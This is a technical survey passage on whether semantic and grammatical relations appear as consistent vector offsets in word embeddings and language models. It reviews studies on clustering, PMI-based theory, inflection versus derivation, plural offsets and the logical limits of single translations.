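Since b stays the same, the pairing that best fits a translation is the one with the smallest total squared offset length. A translation works well if the subjects and objects form two separate groups and each object is much closer to its own subject than to the other subjects. So closeness is part of what makes offsets consistent, but an analogy test is misleading if it counts closeness as evidence of a shared direction. Fournier and colleagues found that relations in which the two members of a pair are more similar tend to have higher pairing consistency.

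### Sorting offsets into relations

If the offsets of a relation are nearly parallel, a clustering program should group them together without relation labels. Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2016), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, tried this with 12,458 word pairs from 15 relations. They left out synonyms and other symmetric relations because those pairs have no natural order, so their offsets have no fixed direction.

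For each relation, they measured how widely its pairs were spread over the clusters. The measure is entropy divided by its largest possible value, so 0 means that all pairs are in one cluster and 1 that each pair is in a cluster of its own. These are some of the results for word2vec:

| Relation | Example | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Verb to third person | accept → accepts | 0.05 |
| Singular to plural | year → years | 0.07 |
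| Present to past tense | know → knew | 0.09 |
| Collective noun | army → ants | 0.21 |
| Verb to noun | approve → approval | 0.31 |
| re- + verb | vote → revote | 0.32 |
| Whole to part | airplane → cockpit | 0.40 |
| General to specific | animal → dog | 0.44 |
| Place or time | aquarium → fish | 0.49 |

The order is again inflection, derivation and then relations of meaning. The real contrast is probably larger than the table shows, because there were at most 80 clusters, and a relation with thousands of pairs, such as whole to part, therefore cannot reach a spread anywhere near 1.

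About 90% of the third-person pairs fell into a single cluster. Most of the exceptions were verbs like *study* and *run* that are also nouns, so *studies* and *runs* can also be plurals. Most of the collective-noun pairs fell into one large mixed cluster of pairs whose second word is an animal, so their fairly low spread reflects the kind of object more than the relation. Whole–part pairs split by topic, with separate clusters for weapons, dwellings and vehicles.

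Vylomova and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognize nine of the relations from labeled offsets. Its average F-score (which combines precision and recall) on held-out pairs was 0.97. Whole–part pairs scored 0.97 and general–specific pairs 0.93, even though their offsets had clustered poorly. Offsets therefore contain a lot of information about relations of meaning even where they are far from parallel. A classifier only has to find a boundary around a relation's offsets, which can still point in quite different directions.

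The classifiers did much worse when the test set also included random word pairs. Only 13% of the pairs they labeled whole–part were correct. They also accepted *turn* → *took* as a past tense and *have* → *works* as a third-person form. In both cases, the second word has the right grammatical form but belongs to another verb. This is the same error as matching France with Beijing.

Training on wrong examples largely fixed this. When Vylomova and colleagues added reversed pairs and pairs with shuffled objects, labeled as incorrect, precision for whole–part pairs rose to 95%, while recall fell from 96% to 84%. But the new classifier found only 13% of verbs with *re-*, down from 29%. Words with *re-* often appear in different contexts from their base words. *Union*, for example, mostly occurs in texts about trade unions, and *reunion* in texts about social gatherings.

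### Word pairs in LLaMA-2

In a language model, parallel offsets between unembedding vectors would have a direct effect on predictions. By the formula for next-token probabilities, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" after text x are

log P(queen | x) / P(king | x) = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

If all male–female offsets are parallel, a single change to λ(x) makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" and "actress" more likely relative to "actor". Park and colleagues made such a change in LLaMA-2, using a vector they computed from the mean male–female offset. After "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen".

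One study tested 27 relations for a shared direction, including ten verb relations, plurals, comparatives, capitals and translations between languages. For each pair, it computed the mean offset of the relation's other pairs and projected the pair's own offset onto that mean. Leaving the pair out of the mean matters when a relation has few pairs. Five unrelated offsets would have an average cosine of about 0.45 with their mean, simply because each one is part of it.

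For 26 of the 27 relations, the offsets aligned with the relation's shared direction substantially better than the offsets of 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was thing → part, as in *bus* → *seats*, which is also the only relation that Park and colleagues took from the lexicographic part of BATS. They used synonyms such as *bad* and *terrible*, but ordered each pair from the more common word to the rarer one, so the shared direction there concerns frequency rather than synonymy. They report histograms without a score for each relation, so the results do not show whether, say, plurals are more consistent than capitals.

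Some of the lists are very short because both words in a pair have to be single tokens, which rules out "princess", for example. There are 63 pairs for plurals but only 15 for capitals, 6 for verb + *-able* and 5 for adjectives with *un-*. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes the single-token requirement and the restriction to concepts with two values as main limitations of the method.

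The random pairs are also an easy baseline to beat. In word2vec, offsets between random words have a concentration of 0, while offsets between wrongly paired words from two coherent groups have one well above 0. The average projection onto the mean offset equals the length of the mean offset, which shuffling does not change. Leaving one pair out alters this slightly, and less so as the list gets longer. Country → capital would therefore have passed almost as easily if Park and colleagues had matched Austria with Paris and France with Vienna. Their test is good evidence that each relation has a direction from one group of words to the other. They would have needed shuffled pairs as a baseline to show that the direction leads from a subject to its own object.

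Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, tested the relation that failed, using a similar method on many more whole–part pairs. They averaged the token vectors for words that LLaMA-2 splits into several tokens. About 70% of the offsets had a positive dot product with the mean direction, compared with random pairs, whose dot products averaged zero. But only 10% to 14% scored higher than the best random pair, so the offsets share at most a weak direction.

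They then computed separate directions for the parts of vehicles, mammals, buildings and birds:

| Pairs | Average dot product with own class's direction | Range for the other three directions |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 33 | −2 to −1 |
| Mammals | 34 | −2 to 9 |
| Buildings | 32 | −2 to 4 |
| Birds | 44 | −2 to 8 |

Offsets are fairly consistent within a class, but the direction from a bird to its parts is almost unrelated to the direction from a vehicle to its parts. Vylomova and colleagues' clusters had already suggested this for word2vec. A low average similarity between offsets across a whole relation can therefore come from several consistent groups with different directions.

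But part of the agreement within a class is probably an artifact. The 51 vehicle pairs involve only seven vehicles, so many of the offsets subtract the same vector. The offsets from *car* to *wheel* and from *car* to *engine*, for example, both subtract the vector for *car*, which makes them more similar regardless of the parts. Words for vehicles and words for their parts may also form two separate clusters, which would make the offsets more similar too. Proietti and Lenci attribute the pattern mostly to similarities among the wholes and conclude that the model has no general direction for parts.

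### Meaning and word form in separate subspaces

Mahajan and colleagues also tested direction alone, with the same rule as Levy and Goldberg. Over all of BATS, the rule was right 15.2% of the time with GloVe and 23.2% with ADA-002, but at most 0.3% of the time with final-layer hidden states from LLaMA3, Mistral and OLMo.

A hidden state contains much besides the meaning of a word, though, such as its spelling and what is likely to come next. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, suspected that this other information was hiding regular offsets in Llama-2-7b. They filtered the hidden states through selected attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer. Each head has a matrix V, which determines what it reads from a hidden state, and a matrix O, which determines how it writes the result back. Feucht and colleagues added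 up the products of these matrices for 80 heads:

L = Σₕ OₕVₕ

They then solved analogies with Lx in place of each hidden state x. For analogies of meaning, such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, accuracy rose from 47% to 80%.

The choice of heads came from an earlier experiment on copying. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) gave models a text containing a multi-token word, such as "waxwing" (*w*, *ax*, *wing*), then repeated the text up to that word. They took one head's output just before the word was due and inserted it into the model as it processed a text without the word. If this made the word's second token more likely, the head was probably carrying the whole word rather than just its first token. They called such heads concept induction heads. Using random tokens, they also found heads that copy one token at a time, called token induction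 heads.

When the researchers disabled the concept heads, Llama-2-7b got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy text. When they disabled the token heads instead, it could no longer copy nonsense and tended to paraphrase sentences it would normally repeat word for word.

The same split appears in analogies. Filtering through the concept heads works best for capitals and for family words such as *uncle* → *aunt*, while the token heads work best for many changes of word form, such as *code* → *coding*. Plural nouns work with either set, perhaps because a plural differs from its singular in both meaning and spelling. The third-person *-s* of verbs works only with the token heads. For comparatives and superlatives, neither set does better than the sum of all the model's heads.

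The 80% accuracy is not comparable with accuracies on BATS, because Feucht and colleagues searched only the words in the same task instead of a whole vocabulary. That makes their test easier, but keeping the question words among the possible answers makes it harder, and many of the errors are question words. If two offsets have equal length, the predicted point is closer to the correct answer than to the subject only when the cosine between the offsets is above 0.5. So 80% accuracy suggests that many of the filtered offsets are close to parallel.

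A calculation shows how a filter can have such a large effect. Suppose the part shared by all of a relation's offsets is a tenth of each offset's squared length, and the rest is unrelated from pair to pair. The mean cosine is then 0.1. A filter that keeps the shared part and removes nine tenths of the rest raises it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.09) = 0.53. A low score in the raw space is therefore weak evidence that a relation has no consistent offset. Comparing types of relation can also mislead, because the scores partly depend on how much unrelated information the vectors contain about each kind of pair.

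But finding a matrix that makes the offsets parallel proves little, since one nearly always exists for so few pairs. The result for Llama-2-7b is more convincing because the heads were chosen for how they copy text, without using the analogy pairs. L has full rank, so strictly speaking it does not project hidden states onto a smaller subspace, but accuracy holds up when Feucht and colleagues keep only its 256 strongest directions.

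No filter of this kind can make the offsets parallel for every relation. The offset from *possible* to *impossible* is the exact opposite of the offset from *impossible* to *possible*, and multiplying both by the same matrix leaves them opposite.

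## Why are inflectional offsets so regular, and how uniform are they?

Making a noun plural changes the words around it in much the same way whatever the noun is. *Many*, *these* and *are* occur more often near *students* than near *student*, while *a*, *this* and *is* occur less often. The same is true of *cars* and *car*. But the context words that change between *Lincoln* and *president* are different from those that change between *Mozart* and *composer*. Static embeddings summarize which words occur near which others, so a regular change in context becomes a regular offset.

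### From context words to offsets

Skip-Gram, the word2vec method, learns two vectors for every word: one for the word itself and one for its role as a context of other words. In another paper of 2014, Levy and Goldberg proved that the dot product of the two approximates pointwise mutual information (PMI). PMI compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

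PMI(x, w) = log [ p(x, w) / (p(x) p(w)) ]

If training worked perfectly, the vector of a word x and the context vector c(w) of a word w would satisfy

x · c(w) = PMI(x, w) − log k

where k is the number of random words that the method contrasts with each real context word. Subtracting this equation for a subject s from the one for its object o gives

(o − s) · c(w) = log [ p(w | o) / p(w | s) ]

Here p(w | o) is the probability of finding w near o. The offset therefore records how much more common each context word is near the object than near the subject. Suppose *many* is 20 times as common near *students* as near *student*, and 20 times as common near *cars* as near *car*. Both offsets then have the same dot product with the context vector of *many*. If the ratios match for every context word and the context vectors span the whole space, the two offsets are identical. The GloVe paper conjectured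 this rule, and *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proved it for Skip-Gram.

### Co-occurrence-shifted PMI

Checking the ratios for every word in the vocabulary is laborious, so Ethayarajh and colleagues also looked for a condition on the words of the analogy alone. It uses what they call the co-occurrence-shifted PMI:

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

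Under their assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors is a linear function of this quantity, with constants λ > 0 and α:

λ ‖x − y‖² = −csPMI(x, y) + α

Their theorem says that two pairs (s₁, o₁) and (s₂, o₂) have exactly the same offset if and only if three conditions hold:

- csPMI(s₁, o₁) = csPMI(s₂, o₂), which makes the offsets equally long.
- csPMI(s₁, s₂) = csPMI(o₁, o₂), which puts the two subjects as far apart as the two objects.
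- The four vectors lie in one plane.

The strict assumptions are that the embedding reproduces the table of PMI values without error, every word is equally likely to occur near itself, and each context vector is the word's own vector times a constant. Real embeddings only approximate these conditions. For random word pairs from Wikipedia, the correlation between negative csPMI and squared distance was 0.50.

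The theorem also has a gap, because its three conditions do not rule out a crossed figure. If s₁ is at (0, 0), o₁ at (1, 1), s₂ at (3, 1) and o₂ at (4, 0), the offsets are (1, 1) and (1, −1). They are equally long, and the subjects are as far apart as the objects, but the offsets are perpendicular. The conditions are therefore necessary but not sufficient. The rule about context ratios does not have this problem.

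The theorem suggests that analogies should be more accurate for relations whose pairs have similar csPMI values. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this on 14 relations from the Google test set, with counts and vectors from Wikipedia. These are eight of them:

| Relation | Variance of csPMI | Median co-occurrences per pair | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of well-known countries | 0.35 | 3,436.5 | 95.4 |
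| Plural nouns | 0.59 | 342.5 | 87.7 |
| Past tense | 1.02 | 444 | 65.1 |
| Comparatives | 1.16 | 194.5 | 87.2 |
| Adjective to adverb | 1.99 | 46 | 50.0 |
| Present participles | 2.97 | 334 | 66.3 |
| Opposites (*ethical* → *unethical*) | 3.00 | 49 | 55.4 |
| Currencies | 4.01 | 19 | 9.2 |

Across all 14 relations, variance and accuracy had a correlation of −0.70. That fits the theory, but the correlation weakens to −0.57 without currencies. Frequency predicts accuracy at least as well, with a correlation of 0.75 between accuracy and the logarithm of the median number of co-occurrences. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the failure on currencies to low frequency, since the embedding reproduces the PMI of rare pairs less exactly.

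The variance of csPMI also tests only the first condition, that the offsets are equally long. Such offsets can still point in different directions. This may be why the variance does not separate inflection from derivation very well. Adverbs in *-ly*, for example, have a lower variance than present participles but also a lower accuracy.

### Words as lists of attributes

The ratio rule says what has to be true of a text for offsets to be equal, but not why a text should be like that. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, give one possible reason. In their model, a word is a list of d attributes with two values each, such as singular or plural, royal or not royal, and feminine or masculine. Each attribute affects the word's contexts independently of the others. The PMI of words i and j is then a sum with one term per attribute:

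PMI(i, j) = Σₖ log Pₖ(aᵢₖ, aⱼₖ)

Here aᵢₖ is the value of attribute k for word i, and Pₖ gives the factor by which the two words' values of that attribute make them more or less likely to occur together. Switching a noun from singular to plural changes only one term. That change depends on the context word j but not on the noun's other attributes, so it is the same for every noun. Embeddings made from the PMI table keep this regularity, and in the model all plural offsets are exactly equal once the embedding has about as many dimensions as there are attributes.

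The model also explains why embeddings work better with the logarithm. Without it, the attributes' effects multiply instead of adding, and analogies get worse as added dimensions bring in these products. In a test on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, Korchinski and colleagues found that embeddings did better with the logarithm and that their accuracy then leveled off with more dimensions.

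Real vocabularies do not contain a word for every combination of attributes, and real counts are noisy. In a simulation with 12 attributes, the researchers kept only 15% of the possible words, which removed more than 97% of the co-occurrence table. They also multiplied the remaining entries by random noise, and analogies still worked very well.

They also deleted the co-occurrences of the pairs themselves, such as *king* with *queen* and *man* with *woman*. Accuracy hardly fell, either in the model or on Wikipedia, because those entries are a tiny part of the table and the offset is spread over all the others. This counts against csPMI as an explanation, since csPMI is calculated from those deleted co-occurrences. A similar csPMI within a relation looks more like a result of regular contexts than the cause of regular offsets.

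All these results concern equal offsets, but offsets can be consistent without being equal in length. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) shows that a contrastive training objective, which moves words toward the contexts they occur in and away from other contexts, is enough to make the offsets parallel.

The weak point of the attribute model is its assumption that attributes are independent, which requires plurality to affect the contexts of fruits, vehicles and people by the same factors. Korchinski and colleagues note that the model also simplifies by leaving out the multiple meanings of words such as *bank* and the hierarchies that some attributes form.

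### Relations that need a matrix

For many relations, the differences in context between the two words vary from pair to pair. *Car* and *engine* differ in different contexts than *bus* and *seats* do, although both pairs link a whole to a part. Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2019), in *Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings*, sort relations by how the contexts change and work out what a model needs in order to represent each kind.

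| What happens to the contexts | Example | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair gains or loses the same contexts | man → king | a vector |
| Subject and object share certain contexts, and the rest can be anything | milk and cheese | a matrix |
| They share certain contexts, and the object adds others from a set | Leipzig → urban center | a matrix and a vector |
| They share certain contexts, and each has others of its own | aircraft → cabin | a matrix and a vector |

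The first row is a translation. *King* occurs in roughly the contexts of *man* plus those of *royal*, and *queen* in roughly those of *woman* plus those of *royal*, so the offsets from *man* to *king* and from *woman* to *queen* are both close to the vector for *royal*. The added contexts do not have to match those of any existing word.

A matrix is needed for shared contexts because only some directions in the space matter. *Milk* and *cheese* are alike in the part of the space that concerns dairy products and breakfast, and a matrix P can keep this part and discard the rest. Adding a vector cannot discard anything. For the last two rows, the model also adds a vector r for the contexts that change, and the pair fits the relation if this distance is small:

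‖Ps + r − Po‖²

This is a weaker condition than an affine map from subject to object. Because P acts on both words, the condition determines the object only within the part of the space that P keeps.

Allen and colleagues tested the theory on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts stored as subject, relation and object. They compared models that learn a vector for every entity and then predict missing facts. TransE adds a vector for each relation. DistMult uses a matrix that only stretches or shrinks each dimension. MuRE uses both such a matrix and a vector, and a restricted version keeps only the vector. The table shows how often each model ranked the right answer in its top ten on a database drawn from WordNet.

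| Relation | TransE | MuRE, vector only | DistMult | MuRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivationally related form | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Instance and class | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Whole and part | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Hypernym | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| All relations | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

MuRE is the best model overall, as the theory predicts. But its vector-only version already scores 14 points higher than TransE, which has the same kind of map but is scored and trained differently. Adding the matrix gains only another five points. The matrix also helps exclude false facts. From a sample, Allen and colleagues estimated that about 73% of the new facts MuRE accepted were correct, compared with 31% for the vector-only version.

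The high scores in the first row do not mean that derivation has a consistent offset. WordNet's relation covers pairs regardless of suffix, including *lodge* and *accommodation*. Allen and colleagues classify it as a relation based on shared contexts, and the models learn a short vector for it. Symmetric relations may also be easy because the training data includes reversed pairs. Allen and colleagues left out the relation *similar to* partly for this reason.

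### Inflection and derivation

In these terms, the plural is close to the first row of the theory, while a derivational suffix often covers several changes of context at once. *Dines* occurs in much the same contexts as *dine*, apart from grammatical differences, but a *diner* can be a person having a meal or a kind of restaurant. The suffix *-er* also makes words for tools (*printer*) and inhabitants (*Londoner*), and *-ment* can make words for activities (*treatment*) or institutions (*government*). Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze note in *DagoBERT* (2020) that derivational affixes generally have several related meanings.

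Speakers are thought to store a derived word separately from its base, so over time it can take on senses and uses that the base lacks. *Idiosyncratic frequency in derivation vs. inflection* gives this as a reason to expect derived words to differ unpredictably from their bases. Inflected forms can change in this way too, as when *khakis* came to mean a type of trousers, but much less often.

One response is to stop using a single offset for each derivational affix. In *Affixation in semantic space*, Marelli and Baroni (2015) represented each affix as a matrix, so that the vector for *nameless* is the vector for *name* multiplied by the matrix for *-less*. If W is the affix matrix and s is the stem vector, the offset is Ws − s, or (W − I)s. This depends on s, so the same affix can change different stems in different ways.

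Linguists disagree about whether inflection and derivation are distinct. Paperno (2018), in *Predictability in the semantic space*, lists many who hold that the two are essentially the same or differ only by degree. Bonami and Paperno (2018) looked for a difference in French. They expected inflection to change meaning more regularly than derivation, so they measured how much the offsets between related word forms varied within each grammatical contrast. On average the offsets varied more for derivation, but the two groups overlapped considerably. They also warned that rare words can distort such comparisons, because a rare form tends to lie further from its base.

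### Offsets in 26 languages

*Corpus-based measures discriminate inflection and derivation cross-linguistically* (Haley, Ponti and Goldwater, 2024) extended the comparison to 26 languages, 21 of them Indo-European. Its almost three million word pairs come from UniMorph, a collection of word forms taken from Wiktionary. The pairs are grouped into constructions, such as the German nominative plural or English nouns formed from verbs with *-ion*, and each construction has at least 50 pairs. UniMorph labels 1,587 of the constructions as inflection and 1,185 as derivation.

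For each construction, Haley and colleagues calculated how much the word changes and how much that change varies, in both spelling and FastText vectors. FastText is a static embedding that also uses pieces of words. For the vectors, this variability is the variance of the offsets, summed over all dimensions.

| Measure | Higher for | Size of the difference (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in spelling | derivation | 0.15 |
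| Variability of the change in spelling | inflection | 0.32 |
| Length of the offset | derivation | 0.67 |
| Variability of the offset | derivation | 1.09 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. If both groups followed a normal distribution, a d of 1.09 would mean that a randomly chosen derivational construction had more variable offsets than a randomly chosen inflectional one about 78% of the time. The difference is large, but the groups still overlap a good deal, as they did in French.

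Some of that difference comes from offset length. If two sets of offsets are equally parallel but one set is 1.5 times as long, its variance is 2.25 times as high. Derivational offsets are longer, so the figure of 1.09 reflects length as well as direction. Pairing consistency is based on cosines, so length does not affect it, and it is also higher for inflection in English word2vec vectors.

The result for spelling goes against what linguists usually expect, which may be partly due to how UniMorph groups words. UniMorph treats the German plural as one construction whether it ends in *-en* (*Frauen*) or *-er* (*Kinder*), but treats English *-ion* and *-ment* as two. This grouping should, if anything, make inflectional offsets look more varied, so it cannot explain why they vary less.

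Word frequency does not seem to explain the difference either. In the 19 languages for which Haley and colleagues had frequencies, none of the four measures had a significant linear correlation with frequency at the level of constructions.

Haley and colleagues then trained two classifiers to tell inflection from derivation, giving them only the four measures and not the language. Logistic regression classified 83% of held-out constructions correctly, and a small neural network 89%. Always guessing inflection would be correct for 57%, and guessing the more common label in each language would be correct for 69%. The measures based on vectors were more useful than those based on spelling, and the measures of variability were more useful than those of the size of the change. But many constructions were close to the boundary between the two categories, and Haley and colleagues conclude that the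 distinction is one of degree.

The network was particularly likely to mislabel inherent inflection as derivation. Inherent inflection adds some meaning of its own, as the plural of a noun does, while the rest of the sentence requires other endings, such as the *-s* in *she follows*. The noun plural, the standard example of a consistent offset, therefore belongs to the kind of inflection that most resembles derivation. In Vylomova and colleagues' clusters, third-person verbs were slightly less spread out than plurals, which is consistent with this, although the difference was small.

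### Plurals of fruits, vehicles and people

English has the same plural ending for apples, cars and presidents, but their singular-to-plural offsets differ. Shafaei-Bajestan, Moradipour-Tari and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic properties of English nominal pluralization*, collected 14,699 nouns with a regular plural from television subtitles and looked up their word2vec vectors. The offsets had a median length of 2.88 and a minimum of 1.1. Their average vector had a length of only 0.64, because the offsets point in so many directions that they largely cancel out.

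If every offset had the median length, the mean cosine between two of them would be about 0.64² / 2.88² = 0.05, far below the average of 0.30 for inflectional relations in BATS. One likely reason is that BATS includes only frequent words with a single part of speech, while this collection includes thousands of rarer nouns whose vectors are less reliable. The consistency of the plural offset therefore depends heavily on which nouns one tests.

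The variation is partly systematic. When Shafaei-Bajestan and colleagues plotted the offsets in two dimensions, nouns for people and nouns for animals formed separate clusters. A classifier given only the offset could assign nouns to 26 broad WordNet categories with 58.4% accuracy, while always guessing the largest category would be right less than a quarter of the time. They suggest that this reflects how groups of things appear in the world. Several cars tend to be in a parking lot or a traffic jam, several oranges in a box, and several bananas in a bunch. The plural then adds different context words for each kind of thing, which violates the attribute model's independence assumption.

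They therefore divided 11,749 of the nouns into 411 narrower classes and gave each class its own average offset. To predict *bananas*, their method adds the average offset for fruits to *banana*. The table shows how often the right plural was the nearest word to the prediction when the singular was excluded, and how often it was among the 20 nearest when the singular was included.

| What the method adds to the singular | Nearest word (%) | Among the 20 nearest (%) |
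|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 92 |
| The average offset of all nouns | 70 | 93 |
| The average offset of the noun's class | 79 | 95 |

When the singular was excluded as an answer, its vector with no offset added was enough to find the plural for 61% of the nouns. Adding a single offset for all nouns raised this by nine percentage points, and using class-specific offsets raised it by another nine. When the singular was allowed as an answer, the single offset never found the plural, and the class-specific offsets found it for 42 nouns.

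The second gain is probably too high, because the class averages, as described, include the noun whose plural the method is predicting. A noun makes up only 3.5% of its class average on average, but the offset common to all nouns is so short that this matters. The dot product between a noun's offset and the overall average is about 0.4 on average, and including the noun in its own class average would add roughly 0.3 even if classes made no difference. Leaving each noun out of its class average would show how much of the gain is real.

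The evidence from classification has a similar weakness at the finer level. The classifier assigned offsets to the 411 classes with 61% accuracy, but it was tested on the same nouns it was trained on. When Shafaei-Bajestan and colleagues classified the singular vectors instead, accuracy was also 61% on the training nouns but fell to 32% on new ones. The result for 26 categories is more reliable, because a classifier can memorize much less when it has over 11,000 examples and few categories. So English plural offsets seem to depend on the kind of noun, but it is unclear how fine the useful classes are.

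### Classes or a matrix

Another way to let the plural offset vary is to use one matrix for all nouns, as Marelli and Baroni did for derivation. Shafaei-Bajestan and colleagues compared this method with the class averages. The matrix predicted the direction of the plural vectors somewhat better and their length somewhat worse, but the two methods generally predicted very similar vectors.

If a single matrix maps singular nouns to their plurals, nouns with similar vectors get similar offsets. The vectors for *apple* and *orange* are close together, so the matrix gives them nearly the same plural offset without any information about fruit. We would therefore expect clusters of offsets even if one matrix applied to every noun, as long as it is not the identity. The clusters show that adding the same vector to every noun is too simple a model of the English plural, but not that speakers or models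 need hundreds of separate plural rules.

Shafaei-Bajestan, Uhrig and Baayen (2022), in *Making sense of spoken plurals*, tried to decide between the two methods by testing how well the plural vectors each predicted matched the sounds in about 750,000 recordings of singular and plural nouns from American television. The predictions from class averages matched better. This evidence is indirect because the test did not measure how close either method's predictions were to the real plural vectors.

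In languages with more inflection, the plural offset also depends on grammatical case. Finnish, for example, has the singular and plural pairs *talossa* ("in the house") and *taloissa* ("in the houses"), and *talosta* ("out of the house") and *taloista* ("out of the houses"). Shafaei-Bajestan and colleagues cite work by Nikolaev, Chuang and Baayen in which the plural offset differed for each of the 14 Finnish cases, and another study that found the same for the six cases of Russian. Number and case evidently do not affect a word's contexts independently. A test set that treated the Finnish plural as one relation would mix 14 offsets.

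Some languages mark such differences in their grammar. Swahili puts nouns for people in one class and nouns for tools and other artifacts in another, each with its own singular and plural prefixes.

### How good is one offset per inflection?

Adding the mean offset to a singular should bring it closer to its plural. If all offsets of a relation have the same length and a mean cosine of 0.30, as in the inflectional part of BATS, the remaining distance is about √(1 − 0.30) = 0.84 of the original. So even for frequent, carefully chosen words, the mean offset covers only about a sixth of the distance. For the 14,699 English nouns, the same calculation with a cosine of 0.05 gives less than 3%.

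Analogy tests can still produce high scores, because a small step in a shared direction is often enough for the right form to rank above other nearby words. The offset describes what a relation's pairs have in common on average, but it is a poor estimate of where a particular plural or past form lies. Inflectional pairs have more in common than derivational ones in most languages researchers have tested.

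Part of the remaining distance is specific to each word and part is noise from limited text. Shafaei-Bajestan and colleagues include a separate error term for each in their formula but do not estimate the size of either. Noise alone could not make the offsets vary by kind of noun or by grammatical case, so a single plural offset would remain an approximation even with unlimited text.

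## Which relations can a single offset represent at all?

Synonyms, hypernyms and occupations cannot have a single exact offset, regardless of the amount of text or training, because the logical form of each relation rules it out. To see why, suppose a translation o = s + b holds exactly for every pair in a relation.

### What an exact translation rules out

Many people share an occupation. If adding the offset b gives Mozart + b = composer and Bach + b = composer, then Mozart and Bach must have the same vector. The same holds in any many-to-one relation for all subjects that share an object. In a one-to-many relation, all objects of the same subject must have the same vector. For example, BATS lists both *canine* and *mammal* as hypernyms of *dog*, but dog + b is a single point, so the two hypernyms would have to share it.

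Synonymy is symmetric, so an offset b that takes sofa to couch must also take couch to sofa. Adding b twice then returns to the starting point, so 2b = 0, which means b = 0 and the two words have the same vector. Longer cycles also require b = 0. In Paccanaro and Hinton's example of adding 3 to a digit modulo 10, ten steps lead back to the start, so 10b = 0.

Hypernyms also form chains. A cat is a feline and a feline is a mammal, so a cat is a mammal. An exact translation b would need cat + b = mammal directly and cat + 2b = mammal through feline, which again gives b = 0.

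| Logical form | Example | Exact translation | Exact affine map |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, without cycles or chains | student → students | possible | possible |
| Many-to-one | Mozart, Bach → composer | the subjects coincide | possible |
| One-to-many | dog → canine, mammal | the objects coincide | the objects coincide |
| Symmetric | sofa ↔ couch | b = 0 | possible |
| Transitive | cat → feline → mammal | b = 0 | the objects coincide |

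Regular plurals and capital cities pass all of these tests, at least when each word has only one correct partner. So do most derivational relations. For example, *argue* has one noun in *-ment*, and *argument* comes from one verb. But derivational offsets are much less consistent than inflectional ones, so logical form can't explain that difference.

Letting the offsets differ in length, as long as they point in the same direction, would help little. *Feline* could then lie one step from *cat*, and *mammal* three steps away in the same direction. But all the animals that share the hypernym *mammal* would have to lie on one line through it, which is hardly more realistic than giving them all the same vector. Symmetric relations would still fail, because the offsets from *sofa* to *couch* and from *couch* to *sofa* point in opposite directions.

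Repeated objects can also inflate offset consistency, as the repeated wholes did for vehicle parts. If *Mozart*, *Bach* and *composer* had perpendicular vectors of length 1, as unrelated words roughly do, the offsets from *Mozart* and *Bach* to *composer* would still have a cosine of 0.5.

Analogy accuracy can also understate how consistent an offset is. Gladkova and colleagues exclude the question words as answers, so if the example pair is Mozart and *composer*, *composer* can't be the answer for Bach. Unless a test skips such questions, they count as errors regardless of the vectors.

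### Antonyms and the order of the pair

Antonymy is symmetric, but a list of antonym pairs can still have a consistent offset if it orders every pair the same way. Suppose the offset from the positive word to the negative word is the same vector b for every pair. If the list always puts the positive word first, as in *clean* → *dirty*, every offset is b. If half of the pairs are reversed, half of the offsets are −b and the mean offset is zero.

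For 50 pairs, k of them reversed, the mean cosine between two offsets is

((50 − 2k)² − 50) / 2450

The average cosine is 1 when no pair is reversed, 0.35 when ten are, and −0.02 when 25 are, although the vectors are the same in all three cases. A low score on antonyms may therefore come partly from the order in which someone wrote down the pairs, since it isn't obvious whether *up* or *down* should come first. Averaging the absolute values of the cosines would avoid this problem, but the result would need its own chance level because absolute values are never negative.

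Sorting by polarity doesn't work for synonyms, because *sofa* and *couch* have no positive and negative member.

### What a matrix adds

An affine map can send different subjects to the same object if its matrix is not invertible. The matrix in the earlier occupation example reproduced the offsets of Lincoln, Mozart and Plato, but it is invertible, so it sends different subjects to different points. If we add Bach at (3, 2), it sends him to (4, 0) instead of to *composer* at (0, 4).

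A matrix whose first column is zeros ignores the first coordinate, so it can map both composers to the same point. Let W have the rows (0, −5) and (0, 4), and let b be (10, −4). This map sends Mozart at (1, 2) and Bach at (3, 2) to *composer* at (0, 4), and Plato at (2, 1) to *philosopher* at (5, 0). The first coordinate now distinguishes individuals, and the second encodes their occupation. The map would also send Lincoln, at (1, 1), to *philosopher*, so he would need a different second coordinate or a third dimension.

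A reflection works for symmetric relations. Let W have the rows (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and let b be zero. If *clean* is at (3, 1) and *dirty* is at (−3, 1), the map sends each to the other. It does the same for *up* at (1, 2) and *down* at (−1, 2), so the order of the words in each pair no longer matters.

No function, whether an offset, a matrix or a neural network, can map *dog* to both *canine* and *mammal*, because a function has only one output for each input. One-to-many relations are therefore also beyond the affine maps that Hernandez and colleagues fitted inside language models. The direction of a relation matters too, because the relation from person to occupation is many-to-one, but its reverse is one-to-many.

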